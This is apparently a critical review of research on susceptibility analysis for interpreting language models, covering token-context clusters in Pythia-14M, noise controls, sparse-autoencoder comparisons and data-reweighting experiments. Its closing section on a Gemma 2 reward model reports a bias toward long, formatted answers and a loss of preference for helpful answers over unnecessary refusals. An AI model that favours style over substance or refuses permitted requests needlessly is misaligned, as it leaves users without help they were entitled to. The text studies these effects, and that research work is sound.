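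The paper describes similar networks for blocks of code, LaTeX formulas and multiple-choice options. In DM Mathematics, the sequence starts with "Let" or "Suppose" (C333, C386, C458), continues through the variable definitions to "What is" (C169) or "Calculate" (C439), and ends with answers such as "True". In HTML and code, the clusters follow the form of the text more than its content.

The clusters in these networks are listed in the catalogue, but the links between them are an interpretation. Gordon and colleagues do not report how often pairs from one cluster occur in the contexts of another, or how often they would by chance. HTML syntax puts a tag name after an opening bracket, so the sequence would exist even if the model handled every position separately. Showing that the model connects the clusters would require an intervention, such as disrupting its handling of opening tags and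 measuring the effect on closing ones.

### How good are the labels?

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the cluster labels, and people then reviewed them. C84 has no description and C201 is labelled "Not clear", so the abstract that Gordon and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 slightly overstates the result when it calls all 510 clusters interpretable. Some other labels add little beyond the token, such as the one for "and" in various contexts (C299). Some descriptions also conflict. For example, C224 is described as fraction bars in one table and as the digits after them in another.

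In the main text, Gordon and colleagues support the labels with a check of 30 randomly selected clusters. They report that in most of these clusters, over 90% of the pairs fit a single theme. The appendix describes a different check, which used 30 random pairs from each of twelve clusters shown in a figure. Gordon and colleagues chose some of the twelve at random and others for their varied tokens or as examples of meaning or grammar. Seven scored above 90%, including all the randomly chosen ones. Only C455, which contains capital letters in names and abbreviations, scored below 75%, at 56%.

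These scores leave out pairs that the scorers found unclear. The cluster of dashes (C161) has 25 pairs that fit, two that do not and three that are unclear, so it scores 25/27, or 93%. Including the unclear pairs in the total would lower its score to 25/30, or 83%. If every cluster were scored that way, only four would be above 90%.

One of the four is C217, the cluster of names in closing HTML tags, which scored 28 out of 30. The scoring used a broader theme that also included citations, and at least four of the 28 are the letter "b" in a citation key. Under the catalogue's narrower label, the score would be at most 24 out of 30, or 80%.

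The seven clusters that scored above 90% are also small, with between 60 and 330 members. The three displayed clusters with more than 1,000 members all scored lower, and they contain 88% of the pairs in the twelve displayed clusters. If this holds across the catalogue, a randomly chosen cluster is likely to have an accurate label, but a pair drawn from all the clusters together is less likely to fit its cluster's label.

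The check measures how many members of a cluster fit its theme, but not how many fitting pairs are elsewhere. C207 contains 330 cases of "be" after "to", and 29 of the 30 sampled fit. It is unknown how many other cases of "to be" the search put in different clusters or left in the main body. Counting them would be easy for a fixed phrase, and would show whether the cluster captures the phrase in general or only some of its uses.

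## Tests: controls, comparisons and interventions

A cluster with a sensible label may not depend on the local posterior, because pairs with similar wording might group together under almost any disturbance of the weights. To test this, Gordon and colleagues repeated the whole analysis of Pythia-14M with plain noise in place of the posterior.

### Plain noise instead of the posterior

One test set nβ to zero. This removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves a Gaussian around the trained weights, with the same spread in every direction. The 780,000 pairs and the clustering algorithm stayed the same.

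| | Local posterior | Plain noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Mean cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Mean token entropy | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

Assuming no clusters overlap, the clusters from plain noise contain about 21% of the pairs, compared with 64% for the posterior. Opening and closing quotation marks also no longer fall into separate clusters, and there is one cluster for `</` in HTML but none for the `<` that opens a tag.

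The sampling distribution therefore matters, but plain noise still produced more than half as many clusters, probably because this control retains a lot of information about the model. Although the draws are chosen without using the loss, each one shows which predictions get worse when a component's weights change. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear metric for cluster quality, and they do not report how many of the 288 noise clusters match any of the 510.

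Removing the loss in this control changes the shape of the noise and also makes it larger in steep directions, where it does the most damage. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the local posterior has a variance of roughly 1/(nβh + γ). With nβ = 3 and γ = 300, that is 1/600 for a curvature of 100, while plain noise has a variance of 1/300 in every direction. The greater damage from moving all the weights could by itself strengthen the baseline that all components share, and so raise the first component's share of the variance. Weaker plain noise, adjusted to raise the loss by the same amount as the posterior draws, would separate the two effects.

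A further control would be Gaussian noise with a variance of 1/(nβh + γ) in each direction, which depends on the loss only through its curvature. If this noise reproduced the 510 clusters, curvature would be enough to explain them, without the other features of the loss that singular learning theory emphasizes. Gordon and colleagues did not run this test, so their result supports using the loss to guide the draws but not the stronger claim that anything beyond curvature matters.

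### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active units. Each unit, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the activations, and many features respond to recognizable patterns in text. If susceptibility clusters reflect real structure, some of them should match SAE features, which come from a very different procedure.

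No trained SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used existing ones for Pythia-70M. They took three layers with 32,768 features each, which gave about 98,000 candidates. For each cluster, they sampled up to 30 pairs and ran Pythia-70M on a window of 60 tokens around y. A feature counted as active on a pair if its value at y was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile of its values in that window. It matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the sampled pairs, or 24 out of 30.

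By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) have a match. To check that the features were specific, Gordon and colleagues measured how often each was active on samples from 20 other clusters, and almost all these baseline rates were below 5%. For example, the cluster of "True" and "False" answers (C250) matches a feature that is active on 90% of the cluster's sampled pairs and 0.2% of the baseline pairs.

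Luck cannot explain the matches, even with so many candidates. A feature can pass the activity threshold at only about 10% of the positions in a window, so the chance of 24 passes in 30 unrelated windows is around 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. A more plausible worry is that many features just respond to a particular token. In most clusters, y varies little, and a feature for the word "and" would be active throughout a cluster of "and" and rarely active elsewhere. It would pass both tests even if it had nothing to do with why "and" followed its context.

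This is more likely because Gordon and colleagues read the features at y itself, after the model has seen y, whereas a susceptibility concerns the prediction of y, which the model makes one position earlier.

Some features match several clusters, so the 259 matches involve fewer than 259 features. One feature in layer 2 matches three clusters of "and" (C55, C59, C112), and one in layer 3 matches two clusters of the exponent operator (C2, C108). One would expect this if the features respond mainly to the token. No feature matches the clusters of variable names (C58), modal verbs (C63) or prepositions (C11), three of those that Gordon and colleagues use to show that different tokens group by role.

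Gordon and colleagues do not report a match rate for arbitrary groups of pairs, such as random samples of occurrences of the same token. If half of those groups also matched a feature, readers would learn little about the clusters from the figure of 50.8%. The 288 clusters from plain noise would be another useful comparison. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into the 50.8% rate, because several features are usually active on one token, while they assign each pair to a single cluster.

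An older method is closer to susceptibilities. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues grouped token-context pairs by the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which each pair would push the weights during training. They noted that the pairs in most clusters involved predicting the same token. One exception was a cluster of line breaks in text of limited width, which Gordon and colleagues also found (C465). It is encouraging that two methods found such an unusual pattern, but Michaud and colleagues did not publish their full set of clusters, so we don't know how much the two sets overlap. Running the gradient method on the same 780,000 pairs would show whether the sampling, which takes much more compute, finds anything extra.

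### Larger Pythia models

Gordon and colleagues also computed susceptibilities for the same pairs in five larger Pythia models. They kept the 510 groups from Pythia-14M, built a new graph from each larger model's vectors, and measured the groups' conductance in it. The conductance was well below 1 in every model up to 1.4 billion weights, compared with about 1 for random sets of pairs, so the groups are not peculiar to the smallest model.

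Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because pairs that share a token probably lie closer together than random pairs in any of these models. Random sets with the same tokens would be a fairer comparison. All the models were also trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. Agreement between them fits the theory that clusters reflect patterns in the data, but it is not evidence about models trained on other text.

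Searching for clusters afresh in the larger models gave weaker results.

| Model | Components | nβ | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 32 | 3 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 56 | 3 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 56 | 3 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 158 | 3 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 | 10 | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 410 | 10 | 249 |

Almost all of these clusters were interpretable, but most of their patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Larger models predict text better and presumably respond to more patterns, so a method that maps a model's structure should find more of them there.

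Gordon and colleagues offer three possible reasons: sampling is harder with more weights, distances are noisier when vectors have more entries, and a model that responds to more modes may spread its clusters out. The second cannot be the whole explanation, because the 31M and 70M models both have 56 components but differ by 104 clusters. The third is hard to distinguish from a failure of the method without an independent list of what the larger models have learned. Gordon and colleagues suggest that dictionary learning, the technique behind SAEs, might recover more structure from the susceptibility vectors because it would allow each pair to combine several patterns.

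The compute required is another obstacle. The runs for the two largest models each used 40 Nvidia H200 GPUs for up to five days (4,800 GPU-hours). These models are tiny by current standards, and Gordon and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated susceptibility analysis at frontier scale.

### Checks against known mechanisms

To show that the shape of the loss reveals what a component does, researchers need to compare that shape with a mechanism they have identified in some other way. A matching feature or a low conductance is not enough. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, made such a comparison in Pythia-1B. Their work is especially useful because they were not involved in developing susceptibilities.

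One study examined bracket matching, in which the model must close nested brackets of several types in the right order. It identified a five-stage circuit by intervening on components' outputs. It then measured the shape of the loss around each of the model's 144 attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, at all 154 training checkpoints. Its main measure, the Fisher trace, adds up how steeply the model's predictions diverge from the original ones when a component's weights move in each direction.

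Changes in a component's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints tracked changes in how much the component mattered under intervention. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean that both sets of changes had the same order. But this correlation mostly reflected a trend shared across the model, so the Fisher trace was better at showing when the model changed than which component was responsible. Some of the paper's other measures were more specific to individual components.

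Ji and colleagues tested the geometry behind learning coefficients but did not compute susceptibilities or clusters. Their result still supports the general premise that the shape of the loss is related to what components do. The shared trend also resembles the dominant first component in susceptibility data, which is another reason to remove what all components have in common before interpreting the rest.

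Their findings about sampling are more troubling. With the usual settings, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence and the draws were little more than plain noise. In Pythia-14M, plain noise gave clearly different clusters from the posterior, which suggests that the loss did influence those draws. Those draws may therefore describe a region where the model no longer behaves like the trained one. Measuring how much the predictions change across the draws would show whether they do.

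The cleanest test against known mechanisms uses programs much simpler than language models. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 38,019 small automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. All of them correctly decide whether each of 28 short strings contains an A or a 0, but in different ways. The researchers made the loss smooth by allowing the rules for moving between states to go wrong with some probability. The components are the 15 rules, each of which determines the next state for a given state and symbol.

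In some of these machines, accepted and rejected strings pass through entirely separate intermediate states. Snikkers and colleagues proved that certain blocks of such a machine's table of susceptibilities must have rank at most 2, meaning that every row of the block is a combination of at most two patterns. In their data, the blocks had low rank for every machine that kept the strings separate and for no other machine. Susceptibilities can therefore provide information about how a program works that isn't available from its input-output behaviour.

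The rank of 2 also illustrates the problem of the shared baseline. Suppose a string never uses a particular rule, so changing that rule leaves the string's loss at zero. Then ℓ_x − L is just −L in the component's own chain, φ_C equals L, and the estimate becomes

χ̂ = E_C[L²] + E_C[L] · E_all[ℓ_x − L].

The first term depends only on the component. The second is the shared profile over the strings, scaled by a number for that component, and together they allow a rank of 2. So a component can have a nonzero susceptibility that varies from string to string, even for inputs it does not affect. The same could happen in a language model, where nobody knows in advance which components affect a prediction.

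The automata also form clusters, but these are clusters of whole programs and are not direct evidence about clusters of token-context pairs. Snikkers and colleagues construct a minimal example in which susceptibilities detect structure that second derivatives miss. Susceptibilities can therefore detect more than curvature in principle, but whether they do so in Pythia-14M is still an open question.

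### Changing the training data

If susceptibilities identify the data that a structure depends on, changing those data should change the structure. Two studies have tried this, although neither targeted any of the 510 clusters.

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet returned to the 3-million-weight model, where the second principal component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. They computed this component's value for each training token, then retrained the model with strongly negative tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. These tokens tend to complete induction patterns. They trained four models for each setting.

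Induction heads almost entirely failed to form when the weight was zero. Wang and Murfet list variance figures for one model per setting, and in these the second component explained 0.98% of the variance at zero weight and 2.96% at the normal weight. Weights of two and four made the circuit form earlier and gave its induction heads higher scores for attending to earlier matches. Models typically had one induction head at the normal weight and often had three at four times that weight. The intervention was not very selective, since removing the tokens also changed the responses to word parts, word ends, numbers and left delimiters. Every change in weight raised the loss on the original data.

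The results went in the predicted direction, but deleting repeated phrases from the training signal should hinder induction no matter how the phrases are found. Wang and Murfet did not compare their weights with a simple rule that picks out repeated pairs. Such a rule would take far less compute, since calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

Two simpler experiments in the same paper come closest to intervening on a group of token-context pairs. Wang and Murfet replaced runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces, and the spacing fin no longer formed a coherent shape. They then replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a similar fin appeared for delimiters. They chose both changes by looking at the UMAP plot, not by calculating them from susceptibilities. The experiments show that these groups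 depend on particular patterns in the data, but they don't show that each group has its own mechanism in the model.

A third experiment tested whether susceptibilities could be used to control which of two algorithms a model learns. Small transformers were trained to classify sequences of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so checking the nesting and counting the parentheses worked equally well in training. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should make one algorithm or the other more complex, as measured by its learning coefficient, and so less likely to be learned. They added more examples of each kind and trained 100 models on each dataset.

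| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More examples meant to discourage nesting | 0.004 |
| More examples meant to discourage counting | 0.497 |

Both shifts were in the predicted direction, since only models that check the nesting do well on the omitted sequences. But the mechanism was not the predicted one. The examples meant to make counting more complex lowered the learning coefficients of both algorithms, with a larger drop for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a first-order estimate.

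By September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet had applied the method to a practical problem in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). They used it on a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot with the scores. Reward models often favour long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers built theirs from Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion weights, and trained it on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

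The researchers measured the bias toward longer or more formatted answers with a benchmark called RM-Bench. The better answer is the longer or more formatted one in its easy questions, and the worse answer is in its hard questions. The researchers used susceptibilities to estimate how the loss on each kind of question would respond to each training pair. They then calculated weights for the pairs that should raise the loss on easy questions and lower it on hard ones, and retrained the model using these weights with five random seeds.

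Accuracy on hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the model relied less on style without becoming a better judge. For chat questions, accuracy became almost equal on the easy and hard versions, at 65.5% and 65.9%, but on hard coding questions it hardly changed.

For comparison, SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features found with SAEs, gained at most 13.2 points on a different reward model, and it needs no retraining. Reweighting based only on length did much worse than reweighting based on susceptibilities. It overcorrected and lost more accuracy on a second benchmark. The induction experiment lacked a simple baseline like this one, which suggests that the susceptibilities contained information beyond the obvious cue of length.

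The weights also helped explain why accuracy fell by 44.1 points on easy questions that test whether the model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight reduced the drop to 13.3 points and left the gain on hard questions intact.

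Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, but the resulting weights could be reused. They raised accuracy on hard questions by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and the researchers also consulted the second benchmark when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark measures the improvement fully independently. The study measured how benchmark losses responded, rather than attention heads, and it involved no clusters. It therefore supports susceptibilities as a guide to the effects of training data, but does not test whether a cluster corresponds to a mechanism inside the model.
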